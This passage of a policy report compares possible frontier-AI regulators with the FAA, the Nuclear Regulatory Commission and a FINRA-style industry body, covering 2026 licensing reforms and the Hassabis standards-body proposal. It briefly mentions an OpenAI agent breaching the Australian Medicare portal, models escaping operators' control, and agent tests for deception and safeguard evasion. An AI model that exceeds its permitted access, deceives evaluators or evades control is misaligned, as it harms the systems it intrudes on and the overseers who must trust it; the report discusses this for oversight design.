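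### What an AI regulator should keep for itself

An AI regulator could let developers or accredited evaluators run most tests, but it would need its own staff to decide what is new. A developer can present a much more capable model as a small update, just as Boeing presented MCAS as an addition to the existing speed trim system. The regulator's staff should measure the change themselves instead of relying on the version number. They should also check that the evaluators tested the version the developer will release, since the FAA's documents described a weaker MCAS than the one that flew.

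The regulator would also need enough experts to run the most dangerous tests itself and repeat some of the others. The FAA's Boeing office had about two technical staff for each aircraft program. The Federation of American Scientists' plan for a larger CAISI would have 80 to 150 technical staff, or 16 to 30 for each of five frontier developers. This much higher ratio is one practical advantage of a narrow regulator.

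The FAA's record suggests several signs that delegation has gone too far:

- The regulator hands over more of the work as the release date approaches, especially work it had first decided to keep.
- Evaluators have to go through the developer's managers to raise a concern with the regulator.
- Inspectors mostly find trivial faults. In 2015 the inspector general found that the FAA's oversight of company units often turned up minor problems such as paperwork errors.
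- The regulator's managers overrule its experts in the company's favor. The House committee found that this happened over the MAX's rudder cables and the 787's protection against lightning.
- The regulator's own staff stop reporting problems. In an FAA survey completed in 2020, 49% of respondents in its safety organization said they didn't report concerns because they thought nobody would address them. Only a quarter of the staff replied, so the true share could be quite different.

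More expertise would not help when managers overrule the experts, as CAISI's small role in the June decisions about Anthropic also suggests. A regulator could require managers to write down their reasons whenever they reject a technical finding, so an investigator could later see who knew what.

### How good the aviation analogy is

Amodei offers two ways to organize the mandatory testing he wants: a government agency "similar to the FAA", or private organizations that the government authorizes and inspects. The choice is less stark than it sounds, because the FAA itself authorizes others to do most of the work. Amodei's private evaluators would at least not be the developer's employees, which would remove one source of the pressure that Boeing's designees felt. (They could still feel pressure if the developer chose and paid them.)

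The larger difficulty is that aviation knows how to measure safety. FAA guidance says that a failure that would destroy an airliner should be expected less than about once in a billion flight hours. Nobody can test an aircraft for a billion hours, so engineers measure how often the parts fail and calculate the rest. Suppose, with an invented figure, that a sensor fails once in 100,000 hours. If a disaster requires two independent sensors to fail in the same hour, the chance is

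1/100,000 × 1/100,000 = 1/10,000,000,000

or once in ten billion hours, which meets the standard. If one failed sensor is enough, the chance is 10,000 times too high.

If a frontier model has two safeguards, multiplying their failure probabilities to estimate the chance that both fail would be badly misleading. The failures aren't independent, because an attacker will look for a request that gets past both. Aircraft engineers agree on the physics of a stall, and can repeat a flight test and expect much the same result. There is no comparable theory of when a model will help build a weapon or escape its operators' control.

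Aviation also has far more experience to learn from. American airlines make more than ten million flights a year, and investigators have studied crashes for decades. Serious AI accidents are few and mostly unlike one another, and a clean record is very weak evidence of safety when it covers few releases. If developers had released 100 frontier models without a catastrophe, the risk could still be as high as 3% per model, which would be intolerable. At that rate, there would be about a 5% chance of 100 safe releases in a row.

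The 737 MAX shows that aviation's measurements, like AI's, are weakest where they depend on assumptions about behavior. Boeing's calculations for MCAS assumed that pilots would respond to a false activation in about four seconds. That assumption was wrong, despite good physics and decades of data. An AI regulator would have to make many more assumptions about how models and their users behave, with less data to check them against.

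The analogy therefore supports adopting the FAA's institutions more than its certificates. An AI type certificate issued today would imply more confidence than the tests can justify, although a regulator could still use weaker tests to find and block an obviously dangerous model. A separate investigator and a confidential reporting system don't need mature tests, and would help build the evidence for them. After OpenAI's agent breached the Australian Medicare portal, for instance, an investigator with access to the company's records could have established what happened and whether anyone had ignored a warning, and published the findings for other developers.

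Much of what is known about aviation safety was learned from crashes, and the FAA itself was created in response to a 1956 collision between two airliners over the Grand Canyon. Mark and Scher warn that reacting afterwards may be too late for AI. A plane crash does limited damage, and engineers can then redesign the aircraft, whereas an engineered pandemic might kill millions before anyone understood the mistake. For a similar reason, Amodei applies his own aviation analogy only to present models. He thinks the most powerful systems may soon be less like airplanes and more like "weaponizable nuclear materials", and may then need stricter rules than he now proposes.

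## Reactor licensing by the Nuclear Regulatory Commission

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) licenses civilian reactors in the United States. Its critics blame it for making new reactors too slow and expensive to build, so it is the most worrying precedent for people who fear that an AI regulator would stifle the AI industry. Congress created the NRC because the previous regulator had a reputation for being too lenient with the nuclear industry.

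### One agency with two jobs

Under the Atomic Energy Act of 1954, the Atomic Energy Commission made nuclear weapons, developed civilian nuclear power and regulated its safety, as the NRC's *Governing Legislation* explains. A strict safety rule could therefore slow the industry the commission was trying to build. During the 1960s, a growing number of critics complained that the commission's rules were too weak on radiation, reactor safety and where plants could be built.

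By 1974 supporters of nuclear power also wanted to separate its regulation from its development, according to the NRC. Separation could help them, because a regulator that seems to work for the industry can't reassure a nervous public. President Ford signed the law dividing the agency in October 1974. The NRC took over regulation in January 1975, and a separate agency that later became part of the Energy Department took over development, according to Wellock and Boyle (2025), the two successors' official historians. Five commissioners head the NRC.

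### From application to operation

*NRC Needs to Take Additional Actions to Prepare to License Advanced Reactors* (2023), a report by Congress's audit agency, the GAO, describes two ways for a company to get a reactor licensed. In the older one, the company gets a construction permit based on a preliminary safety analysis, then applies for an operating licence before it finishes building. It therefore risks spending billions on a plant it may not be allowed to run.

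The newer way is a combined licence, which covers both construction and operation. Before the plant starts up, the NRC only has to verify that it passes the inspections and tests listed in the licence. A company can also have a design certified for 15 years without naming a site, so that later applicants can reuse the approval.

Either way, NRC staff review the plant's safety and its environmental effects. A committee of outside experts, the Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards, examines the application and the staff's work, and the NRC holds a public hearing. Once a plant is running, NRC employees called resident inspectors work there full time. The SAFE AI Act would similarly place government evaluators inside AI companies.

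The NRC bills applicants for its staff's time. The NRC's *New Reactors Business Line Fee Estimates* (2025) gives the hours for completed reviews, and the last column multiplies the average by the 2024 rate of $317 an hour:

| Approval | Staff hours, lowest to highest | Average hours | Cost of average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early site permit | 14,626 to 64,940 | 29,104 | $9 million |
| Combined licence | 44,269 to 178,160 | 89,261 | $28 million |
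| Design certification | 108,000 to 257,104 | 179,395 | $57 million |

Contractors add about $5 million to the cost of the average combined licence. The Nuclear Innovation Alliance (2021), an advocacy group, objects that these bills are open-ended and arrive before the company has revenue, which is hardest on newcomers with little capital. Hourly billing also makes applicants pay more when the regulator is inefficient.

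### The NuScale review

NuScale Power applied at the end of 2016 to certify a small modular reactor that could be built in a factory. The NRC accepted the application in March 2017 and finished its safety review in August 2020, on its 42-month schedule. Certification also requires a formal rule, which according to Fortune (2023) the NRC completed in January 2023, six years after NuScale applied.

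NuScale Power says it spent more than $500 million and 2 million hours of labour preparing the application. The NRC's bill was much smaller. NuScale counted 115,000 hours of review in the first of six phases, or about $36 million at the 2024 rate. If the full review took as long as the longest certification in the table, it would have cost about $82 million. Much of the $500 million presumably paid for engineering that any buyer would have wanted. The NRC's *Counting the Costs on Advanced Reactor Reviews* (2015) likewise attributes most of an $800 million estimate for another reactor to design and testing. Taxpayers also helped, with more than $400 million in federal funding since 2014, according to the Department of Energy's *NRC Approves First U.S. Small Modular Reactor Design*.

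The NRC's *Lessons Learned from the U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission Staff's Review* (2022) found fault with both NuScale and the NRC. NuScale had applied before it finished designing the pipes or testing a new valve in the emergency cooling system, and the tests forced it to change the design partway through the review. The NRC never told NuScale how many hours it expected to bill, and it exceeded its internal estimates. Some reviewers didn't know how much the part they were checking mattered to the reactor's overall safety, so they spent too long on minor risks.

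NuScale complained that the burden had "steadily increased from one applicant to the next", whether or not the new demands made reactors safer. It asked for a formal way to appeal the staff's interpretations. The staff declined, saying applicants could already take disagreements to senior managers or the commissioners.

The NRC reviewed a second NuScale design faster. The company completed that application on January 1, 2023, and the NRC approved it in May 2025, two months early, according to the NRC's *NuScale US460 Standard Design Approval Application Review*. The comparison makes the NRC look slightly better than it should, because the new reactor was a more powerful version of one it already knew. No plant was built under either approval. In November 2023 NuScale and a group of Utah utilities cancelled the first planned plant after the expected price of its electricity rose and too few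 towns signed up to buy it.

### Did regulation stop nuclear construction?

Burdick, Wagner and Gehin (2023), in *Recommendations to Improve the Nuclear Regulatory Commission Reactor Licensing and Approval Process*, told Congress that licensing accounts for a significant share of a new project's time and cost, and may lead companies to abandon reactor projects or never start them. They work for Idaho National Laboratory, which develops reactors for the Energy Department, so they come from the side of the 1974 split that promotes nuclear power.

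Their best evidence comes from 13 of the hearings that the law requires even when nobody objects to a reactor. Each hearing added four to seven months, and none changed the staff's conclusion, though two led to extra conditions, mainly because of the Fukushima accident in Japan. Knowing that a hearing was coming may have made the staff more careful, but six months is a long delay for that benefit. GAO notes that nuclear companies rely heavily on debt, so delays can also increase their interest costs.

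The strongest evidence on the other side is the number of licensed reactors that companies didn't build. The list compiled by Burdick and colleagues shows combined licences for 14 reactors at eight sites, and companies have finished only two of them, both at the Vogtle plant in Georgia. Broadband Breakfast's *Nuclear Regulatory Commission Overhauls Licensing Framework* (2026) repeats a think tank's lower count of only two plants approved since 1989.

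The Vogtle reactors got their licence in February 2012 and opened in 2023 and 2024, about seven years late. They cost more than $30 billion, over twice the original estimate. Construction began before the detailed design was finished, the supply chain had little recent experience, and the reactors' designer, Westinghouse, went bankrupt during construction. Two more reactors of the same design, in South Carolina, cost about $9 billion before their owners stopped work in 2017. Nobody started building the other ten licensed reactors. By then, fracking had made natural gas cheap and demand for electricity had barely grown in years. Weak demand had also hurt the industry in the mid-1970s, when utilities were cancelling reactor orders several years before the Three Mile Island accident of 1979.

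The NRC's fees for an average certification and combined licence came to about $90 million, or 0.3% of the cost of the two Vogtle reactors. Fees understate the cost of regulation, though, because they leave out the price of parts that meet nuclear standards and the wages of workers who wait for an inspection or redo a weld. In the 1970s and 1980s, new safety rules forced changes to half-built plants while interest rates were high, so it is hard to separate the effects of the two on costs.

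Licensing costs much more per kilowatt for a small reactor. An average combined licence costs $15 per kilowatt when spread over Vogtle's roughly 2,200 megawatts. For a single one-megawatt reactor, it would cost $33,000 per kilowatt, more than twice Vogtle's construction cost per kilowatt. The NRC would presumably spend fewer hours on such a simple reactor, but it would need to spend far fewer to make the licence affordable.

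The NRC probably didn't stop the large reactors it licensed after 2012, but it may well have discouraged small companies with new designs. The five or so frontier AI developers are more like the owners of Vogtle than those small companies. They could easily afford a review costing tens of millions of dollars, but if a general AI regulator charged a start-up the same amount, it might put the start-up out of business.

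### How a rule can tighten without limit

American radiation rules limit doses to 5 rem a year for a nuclear worker and 0.1 rem for a member of the public. They also require operators to keep doses below those limits "as low as reasonably achievable", a principle known as ALARA. The principle also covers hospitals and universities that use radioactive materials (McDermott, 2026, *As Trump boosts nuclear power, regulators seek to eliminate a longstanding radiation*).

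ALARA rests on the linear no-threshold model, which assumes that the risk of cancer is proportional to the dose, down to zero. Scientists have good evidence of the risk at high doses. At low doses, a radiation researcher told Texas Public Radio's *Nuclear regulator prepares to abandon a decades-old radiation safety rule* (2026), any extra cancers can't be distinguished from those that roughly 40% of Americans develop anyway.

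If the model is right, every reduction does some good, so only its cost can be a reason to stop. Let *c* be the cost of preventing one more rem of exposure and *v* the most that society is willing to pay for it. An operator should keep reducing doses while

*c* < *v*

Suppose *v*, the value of preventing one rem of exposure, is $5,000. A $20,000 shield that prevents 10 rem is worth buying because it costs $2,000 per rem. A second $20,000 shield that prevents only one more rem is not, because it costs $20,000 per rem. A fixed *v* therefore sets a clear limit on what the rule requires. Without it, "reasonable" can come to mean whatever the most cautious plant already does, and each improvement there raises the standard for every other plant.

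The NRC does publish a figure for *v*, but in its July 2026 proposal to abolish ALARA, it reported that companies generally set their own figures well above it and that these vary widely. It concluded that people had often applied such standards "without a reasonable stopping point". Five years earlier, it had rejected petitions to drop the principle, explaining that ALARA required only reasonable effort, not the lowest possible dose. The NRC still considers that description of the rule correct, but now says that practice has differed from it. An executive order had also directed it to reconsider.

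NRC chairman Ho Nieh compares ALARA, the requirement to keep radiation doses "as low as reasonably achievable," to telling drivers to obey a 55-mile-an-hour limit and also to drive as slowly as reasonably achievable. Edwin Lyman of the Union of Concerned Scientists, a watchdog group, told Texas Public Radio that removing ALARA would take away companies' incentive to keep the practices that protect workers and the public. Under its proposal, the NRC would require more precautions as doses approach the limit but wouldn't declare any dose safe. The agency considered setting a threshold below which doses would count as safe but rejected it for lack of scientific support, according to Mondaq's *NRC Proposes Overhaul Of Radiation Protection Framework* (2026).

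The NRC expects the whole proposal to save the industry about $9.5 million a year, which is tiny for the industry's size. Either ALARA was never a major burden, or most of its cost came from keeping new reactors from being built, which an estimate based on existing facilities would not count. Nieh expects little change at existing plants and more benefit for designers of small reactors, which fits the second explanation.

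A duty to make an AI model "as safe as reasonably achievable" could tighten in the same way, since testers can always look for one more jailbreak. Each fix can also make the model less useful, as happened with ordinary programming when Anthropic repaired Fable. A regulator would need to say in advance how much lost usefulness a safety improvement was worth. That would be harder than putting a dollar value on a rem, because nobody has a comparable unit for the danger from a model.

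### The case for strict licensing

No member of the public is known to have died from radiation released by an American commercial reactor, but there have been near misses. In 1975 a worker checking for air leaks with a candle started a fire at the Browns Ferry plant in Alabama, and in 1979 about half the core of a reactor at Three Mile Island melted. The NRC is not solely responsible for the industry's safety record, because owners also had billions of dollars of their own to lose. But Burdick and colleagues, who want much faster licensing, agree that the NRC is internationally regarded as the leader in nuclear safety.

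A trusted regulator can also greatly help an industry that people fear. The Shoreham plant on Long Island was complete by the mid-1980s but never sold any power, because state and county officials refused to take part in its evacuation plan. After Fukushima, Germany promptly closed eight reactors, though none of them had had an accident. AI developers could face a similar reaction after a disaster, even one that a competitor caused, and a credible regulator might help the careful ones keep operating. This benefit is very hard to measure, and strict rules may convince some people that a technology is more dangerous than it is.

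### The reforms of 2024 to 2026

The ADVANCE Act of 2024 cut the hourly rate the NRC charges developers of advanced reactors and gave the agency new ways to recruit staff. It also required the NRC to rewrite its mission statement to include regulating efficiently and without unnecessarily limiting the benefits of nuclear power. Burdick and colleagues had proposed a similar change a year earlier, citing the FAA as a safety agency with a broader mission.

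President Trump's executive order of May 23, 2025 went much further. It gave the NRC 18 months to decide on an application for a new reactor. It also required the agency to revise its rules completely, proposing changes within nine months and issuing final versions within 18, according to Mondaq's *Ordering The Reform Of The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (Trump EO Tracker)*. The order set a goal of quadrupling American nuclear capacity by 2050. The next month Trump dismissed one of the five commissioners, Christopher Hanson, who said the president had given no cause.

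By March 2026 the NRC had 28 rules under way in response, Zhang (2026), in *NRC Mulls Changes to Radiation Safety Requirements*, reported. The main changes this year include:

- A new licensing framework, final in March, that lets designers of unconventional reactors show that they are safe without following rules written for large water-cooled ones. Congress had asked for it in 2019.
- Standard environmental findings, in force since May. National Law Review's *NRC's Generic Environmental Impact Statement Streamlines Environmental Review for New Nuclear Projects* (2026) explains that applicants who meet the conditions can rely on them for 100 of 119 issues.
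- A rule finalised in October that lets applicants reuse test data from Energy Department and military reactors.
- Time limits for contested hearings, which The Vanguard USA's *NRC sets six-month limit for some contested hearings* (2026) gives as 18, 12 or six months depending on complexity. Hearings will now run alongside the staff's review instead of after it.

It is too early to know whether these changes will get more reactors built. NuScale's second approval came within days of the executive order, so the order can't explain its speed. The NRC has also been slow to rewrite its rules. ExecutiveGov's *NRC Finalizes Rule on DOE, DOW Reactor Demonstration Data* describes the October rule as the first major change to reactor regulations finalised under the order, and by then 17 of the 18 months had passed.

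The NRC is losing the people who would have to meet the new deadlines. It reports that it hired 117 people and lost 290 in fiscal 2025, out of a workforce of about 2,800. The White House wants to cut nearly 200 more positions. FedScoop's *NRC finalizes rule allowing commercial reactor license applicants to reuse DOE, DOD* quotes Commissioner Bradley Crowell telling Congress in May that the agency had lost its most senior staff and would replace them with "interns and fellows". The NRC is trying to speed up with fewer people, whereas the FDA became faster by hiring reviewers as it took on deadlines.

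### What an AI regulator could learn

CAISI's position is a little like the Atomic Energy Commission's, because it belongs to a department whose main job is to promote business. That does limited harm while CAISI can only give advice. If Congress gave it a veto, the Commerce Secretary would be responsible both for promoting American AI companies' sales and for holding back their products, which is a good reason to put the veto elsewhere. But moving an office doesn't protect it from the president. The NRC has been separate from the Energy Department for 50 years, and its July proposal still lists global competition in AI among its reasons for acting urgently.

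Writing the benefits of AI into the regulator's mission seems wise, because an agency whose law mentions only safety has no official reason to worry about blocking something good. But the wording matters. The ADVANCE Act tells the NRC not to limit nuclear power unnecessarily, which leaves it free to refuse an unsafe reactor. A target for national nuclear capacity puts pressure on it to approve more reactors. The equivalent for AI would be a duty to keep a certain lead over China, which would make it hard for the regulator to stop the leading American model.

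Legal deadlines work best when the review period starts with a complete application. NuScale's unfinished design wasted both sides' time, and an AI developer could cause the same problem by submitting an early version of a model and changing it during the review. An AI regulator could start the review period only when it had the version meant for release. It should then have to tell the developer within a few days if anything was missing. Otherwise, it could delay a model indefinitely by calling the application incomplete.

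### Where the nuclear analogy fails

The two-step reactor licence would suit AI less well, with one approval before training and another before release. Engineers can predict a great deal about a reactor from its drawings, before anything dangerous exists. But *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* points out that people often discover what a model can do only after training it. A permit to train would therefore depend mostly on the amount of computing and the developer's precautions, and the regulator would not have good evidence until the model already existed.

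Reactors are also easy to find and hard to move. Even the small ones that fit on a truck need fuel that companies need permission to hold. Radiant, which plans to make one-megawatt reactors, has had to apply for a licence to receive and store its fuel at a site in Tennessee, according to The Vanguard USA's *NRC Issues Pathway for DOE-Tested Reactors, Radiant FONSI* (2026). The NRC knows where all the fuel is and can shut down a plant if its operator breaks the rules.

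Advanced chips are the closest thing AI has to reactor fuel. They are easier to control in one respect, because fewer companies are involved in making them. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* counts only one to three companies at many steps of the AI supply chain, compared with six to 59 manufacturers for each controlled nuclear item. That advantage would shrink if better algorithms reduced the computing needed, or if developers learned to spread training across many small sites. Controlling chips is also much less effective once a model exists, because running a copy takes far less computing than training the original.

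Site protection is the part of reactor licensing that carries over best to frontier AI. Stealing a model's weights by copying them leaves the original in place, so the owner may not notice. The thief can then make more copies, and withdrawing the developer's licence would not stop their use. Mark and Scher suggest requiring developers to build in accident prevention as reactor owners must, for example by keeping dangerous systems off outside networks and blocking attempts to copy the weights out. A regulator could inspect a data centre for these precautions much as the NRC inspects a plant, but it would have to do so before the developer finished training the model, long before any application to release it.

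## An industry-funded body modelled on FINRA

The FDA, the FAA and the NRC are government agencies, though the FAA leaves most of its checking to company employees. FINRA, which handles the everyday regulation of American stockbrokers, is a private corporation funded by the brokers. In July 2026 Demis Hassabis, then the chief executive of Google DeepMind, proposed a body like FINRA for frontier AI. Within days, Bloomberg reported that the Treasury Secretary had helped develop a similar plan.

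### How FINRA works

The Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA) is a self-regulatory organisation, a private body that makes and enforces rules for its industry under the supervision of a public agency, in this case the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). FINRA writes conduct rules for brokerage firms, monitors whether firms follow them, runs brokers' qualifying exams and refers suspected fraud to the SEC, according to the law firm Carlton Fields' *FINRA’s Sky Isn’t Falling (Just Yet)*. It has about 4,000 employees and oversees roughly 3,300 firms and more than 600,000 brokers. It spends well over $1 billion a year, mostly from industry fees, while CAISI has about $15 million.

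Brokerage firms have had to join since 1983, according to Quinn Emanuel's *FINRA Under Fire*, and FINRA's rules have the force of law once the SEC approves them. FINRA's enforcement staff bring cases before its hearing officers, who can impose fines, order a firm to repay customers, or expel it. A firm that loses can appeal to a council inside FINRA, then to the SEC, and then to a federal court.

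FINRA's record is mixed. It examines thousands of firms that the SEC would struggle to cover alone. But its predecessor, on whose board Bernard Madoff had once sat, regularly examined his brokerage and missed the largest Ponzi scheme in history. FINRA pointed out that the fraud ran through an investment-advice business outside its jurisdiction. An AI body that tested only released models would similarly miss problems in models that developers use only internally.

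### What Hassabis proposed

The idea was a few months old by July. A contributor to Lawfare had suggested a FINRA for AI in April, and Google had adopted the structure in a policy framework in June. Hassabis, in *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age*, describes a "Standards Body" that would work roughly as follows:

1. The body sets thresholds on a group of benchmarks. A model that reaches them is "Frontier-class", and models below them are exempt.
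2. Developers voluntarily share each frontier model up to 30 days before release.
3. The body tests the model for hacking ability, biological threats and other serious dangers. Tests of agents look for deception and attempts to get around safeguards. Federal agencies and the national laboratories help where national security is involved.
4. Once the tests have proved effective, a model must pass them before its developer can deploy it in the United States.
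5. After release, the developer works with the body to fix any critical weakness.

The body would revise the tests often, perhaps every quarter. Developers would help write them at first. Later the body would write its own and keep them private so that nobody could train a model to pass them. Its board would include independent experts and representatives of open-source AI. Hassabis also says the body could coordinate a slowdown among the leading developers if the danger became serious enough.

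The plan's fourth step is licensing, so it ends up stricter than OpenAI's, which never lets CAISI block a release. It starts more gently than Amodei's, which calls for a federal agency that can block a model from the agency's first day. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) describes the main difference between Amodei and Hassabis as whether the government alone should have the final say.

Hassabis doesn't say who would decide that the tests are good enough to become compulsory. If the body's own board decides, developers would be funding the organisation that chooses when they start to need permission to release a model. They might not want this to happen soon, and because every test of a frontier model has known weaknesses, they would always have a credible reason to delay.

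The comparison with FINRA is also loose. FINRA qualifies people, inspects firms and punishes misconduct, but it doesn't test each stock before a broker may sell it. Testing a product before sale is much closer to what the FDA and FAA do. Hassabis borrows FINRA's funding and legal form, but FINRA's record is weak evidence of how well the testing would work.

The proposal could cover open models and foreign ones, which is a clear improvement on the administration's unpublished framework. Enforcement would be difficult, though, because the government could forbid American companies to host a Chinese model that hadn't been submitted but couldn't stop people from downloading it.

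### The Treasury plan and what became of it

Eastland and Cook of Bloomberg reported in July that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had helped develop a plan for an independent AI regulator that would report to the SEC. Technology executives had complained about how officials had improvised in restricting Anthropic's models and delaying OpenAI's. Susie Wiles, the White House chief of staff, was reviewing the plan. It remained unclear which tests the regulator would run, who would fund it and what the SEC would do.

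Hassabis's recommendations drew early praise from Satya Nadella of Microsoft, Sam Altman and Elon Musk. In Axios' *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog* (2026), Hassabis described the signals from the administration as "very positive" and hoped to have the body operating before the end of the year.

Officials then circulated a draft executive order to create a self-regulatory organisation for the companies that make the most advanced models. The order stalled in August, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Executive Order for New AI Regulator Stalls*. Hindustan Times' *Inside the White House Tussle to Sway Trump on AI* reports that Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Jensen Huang of Nvidia and, despite his earlier praise, Musk had each argued against the plan to President Trump. They questioned who would be chosen for the body and feared it could concentrate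 power in OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. Trump did not agree to the plan.

All three objectors had commercial reasons to prefer lighter rules, but their concern about concentrated power is serious, and smaller developers share it. Aidan Gomez, head of the Canadian company Cohere, accused the largest American labs of forming a "cartel" under the guise of safety, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026). Gomez accepts that AI needs guardrails but objects to his biggest rivals writing them.

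Bessent's public emphasis changed too. FedScoop's *Treasury’s Scott Bessent says no liability exemptions for AI labs* reports that in mid-September he warned a House committee against letting the large labs achieve regulatory capture. By early October, he was calling on the industry to police itself, according to The Straits Times' *US AI task force, led by Jay Clayton, to report*.

Google, OpenAI and Anthropic went ahead with plans for a private body, with no government oversight, that they hoped to launch by early 2027 (Stan, 2026, *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI*). It would set standards for testing models before release, reporting incidents and certifying outside auditors. The reports don't explain how it would enforce these standards. By December the administration was relying on the voluntary White House Accord. Hassabis, who had stepped down from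 running Google's AI efforts in August and now chairs Google DeepMind, was still campaigning for international standards, according to The National's *King Charles leads push against 'misuse' of AI technology* (2026).

### The case for this form

The usual argument for an industry-funded body is speed. In September 2025 the Washington Examiner published an argument for abolishing FINRA and similar bodies because they are unaccountable. A year later, the Washington Examiner's *Trump’s FINRA for AI sounds odd* (2026) argued that the form might suit frontier AI after all, because AI changes faster than federal rulemaking. A private body could replace an outdated test within days.

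Hassabis wants new tests about every 90 days, but FINRA's own rule changes can take much longer. FINRA usually has to submit them to the SEC, which can take up to 240 days after publishing a proposal to decide. If the SEC misses the final deadline, the law deems the rule approved. Congress could let an AI body change its tests freely and require approval only for its broader rules. That seems workable, but the government would give up control of the tests, which matter most because they would determine which models pass.

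The argument about pay is stronger. The ordinary federal pay scale stops a little below $200,000 a year, and frontier developers pay experienced researchers far more. An industry-funded body could pay much closer to those salaries and afford the computing power for large tests.

Under shared standards, each developer would also lose less by being cautious, because its rivals would face the same delay. This works only if the rivals join, and the heads of Meta and xAI opposed even the version that the government would have supervised.

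Supporters also hope to avoid building a new department. They would avoid some of that work, but someone in government would still have to understand the tests well enough to overrule the body. The SEC knows a lot about brokers but has little experience testing AI models for biological or hacking dangers. Drawing on finance, Steele (2026) similarly concludes in *Financial Crises Teach Us That AI Self-Regulation Must Not Replace a Broader Regulatory Framework* that self-regulatory organisations can play a narrow role but can't replace public oversight.

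### Who pays the examiner

Nguyen and two colleagues, writing for the Council on Foreign Relations, think a FINRA-style body could be a reasonable answer if its designers solve five problems. Nguyen has worked as the NSA's chief AI officer, and Tabassi, one of the two colleagues, as chief AI adviser at NIST.

Their first objection concerns independence, and they compare the proposal to how credit-rating agencies earned money before the 2008 financial crisis. A bank that bundled mortgages into a security chose and paid the agency that rated it. A top rating made the security easy to sell, and an agency that refused to give one could lose the fee to a competitor. The commission that Congress set up to investigate the crisis found that Moody's later downgraded 83% of the mortgage securities it had given its top rating in 2006.

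A single AI body would have no competitor, so a developer couldn't choose an easier examiner. But it would depend on very few payers. If it cost $100 million a year and five developers paid equal shares, losing one would remove $20 million. FINRA has thousands of payers who can't leave. Compulsory fees would greatly reduce the danger of depending on so few, but Hassabis's plan starts with a voluntary period, during which the body would write the tests that might later become law.

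FINRA addresses the conflict of interest by having more public members than industry members on its board. Nguyen and colleagues doubt that this is enough, because public members can develop conflicts of their own and the board's priorities can drift.

The second problem is secrecy. An AI body might discover that a model can break into a power grid, which is a national security secret of a kind that FINRA's examinations don't produce. It would also have early access to every leading developer's models, making it one of the world's most valuable targets for spies. Without intelligence agencies' involvement, the body might miss dangers that only they know how to look for, but if they took too much control, it could become an extension of them without their legal protections.

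Nguyen and colleagues also expect allies in Europe and Asia to be reluctant to let an American body, funded by American companies, set international standards. They are concerned about capacity too, because developers now grant access one release at a time, under confidentiality agreements, and most people who can test frontier models work for developers. The measurements are also immature, so Nguyen and colleagues would certify a developer's processes and continuous monitoring rather than a single version of a model.

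Nguyen and colleagues' main remedy is to split the work in three. People paid entirely from non-industry money would define what "safe" and "tested" mean. Developers would pay for shared testing tools, perhaps through MLCommons, an engineering body that already runs AI benchmarks. Institutions with a record of public-interest work would run the evaluations. For example, they suggest pairing RAND, which has decades of experience with classified research, with a civil-liberties group such as the Center for Democracy & Technology.

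This would keep developers' money away from the question where it could do the most harm. Neutral money is harder to find, because Congress gives even CAISI very little, and some of the biggest private donors to AI safety research, including Dustin Moskovitz and Jaan Tallinn, were early investors in Anthropic. Three sets of institutions would also have to finish together within 30 days. Nguyen and colleagues do have a good answer to the danger of developers walking away. They propose multiyear agreements that tie funding to access, including access to internal models, so that a company can't quietly withdraw either one.

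### What the Constitution allows a private regulator to do

The most important recent test of FINRA's powers involved Alpine Securities, a brokerage in Salt Lake City. In 2022 a FINRA panel found that Alpine had misused customers' money and charged unfair prices, and ordered it to stop. FINRA later concluded that Alpine had broken the order more than 35,000 times, and in April 2023 it began a fast-track proceeding to expel the firm, according to AltsWire's *Court Dismisses Alpine's Constitutional Challenge to FINRA Authority*.

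Alpine had already sued, arguing that if FINRA is private, Congress has given it too much government power, and that if it is part of the government, nobody appointed its officers as the Constitution requires. In November 2024 a federal appeals court in Washington unanimously stopped FINRA from expelling Alpine before the SEC had reviewed the decision. Sidley's *Securities Enforcement and Regulatory Update* (2024) notes that the judges split 2–1 on FINRA's broader authority. The Supreme Court declined to hear the case in June 2025, as Venable's *Supreme Court Denies Certiorari to Decide FINRA Authority* (2025) explains. FINRA changed its rules to require SEC review before a fast-track expulsion takes effect.

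On April 23, 2026, Judge Beryl Howell dismissed the rest of Alpine's suit. She held that FINRA is private and that its powers are lawful because it is "subordinate to the SEC". She had no jurisdiction over Alpine's claim to a jury trial. That claim belongs directly in an appeals court, according to Bloomberg Law's *Finra Gets Brokers’ Challenge to Enforcement Power Tossed* (2026).

The wider dispute continues. In March, another appeals court rejected a challenge on procedural grounds but suggested that the man FINRA had punished might otherwise have been entitled to a jury. In April, two brokerages and their chief executive filed a new suit in Delaware. In October, Corso (2026) reported in *Justices Urged To Hear Case Targeting FINRA Enforcement* that a broker had asked the Supreme Court to consider FINRA's in-house fines.

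Morgan (2026) argues in *One Problem with a FINRA-Like Regulator for Frontier AI* that FINRA is unconstitutional and that Congress therefore shouldn't copy it. That goes well beyond what the courts have held, but the Alpine decisions suggest that a private AI body would be legally safest if it could only recommend blocking a model and a public agency made the decision. Blocking one model is less drastic than expelling a firm from its industry, but it could still cost a developer billions of dollars.

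A private regulator's best legal defence is a public supervisor with real control over it. In 2020 Congress gave a private authority power over horse-racing safety, under the Federal Trade Commission. A federal appeals court struck the arrangement down because the commission could not change the authority's rules. Congress then gave the commission that power, and another appeals court upheld the amended law, though in 2025 the Supreme Court told the lower courts to reconsider their conflicting decisions. To have real control over an AI regulator, the supervisor would need enough expert staff to review an urgent decision within days, so the government would save less on experts than the plan's supporters hope.

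### When rivals write the rules together

American antitrust law forbids competitors to make agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. Competitors may set technical standards together, but a standard can also keep a rival out. In Allied Tube v. Indian Head (1988), the Supreme Court refused to shield makers of steel electrical conduit from antitrust liability after they recruited 230 people to join a private fire-safety association and vote against approving plastic conduit. Leading AI developers could similarly write a test that suits their own safeguards and that a cheaper open model can't pass.

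Federal supervision can reduce this legal risk. In Gordon v. New York Stock Exchange (1975), the Supreme Court allowed stock exchanges to fix commission rates, normally a plain antitrust violation, because the SEC had the power to supervise them. The private body that the three companies are planning would have no such supervisor. A 2004 law shields qualifying standards organisations from triple damages, but not the companies that take part in them.

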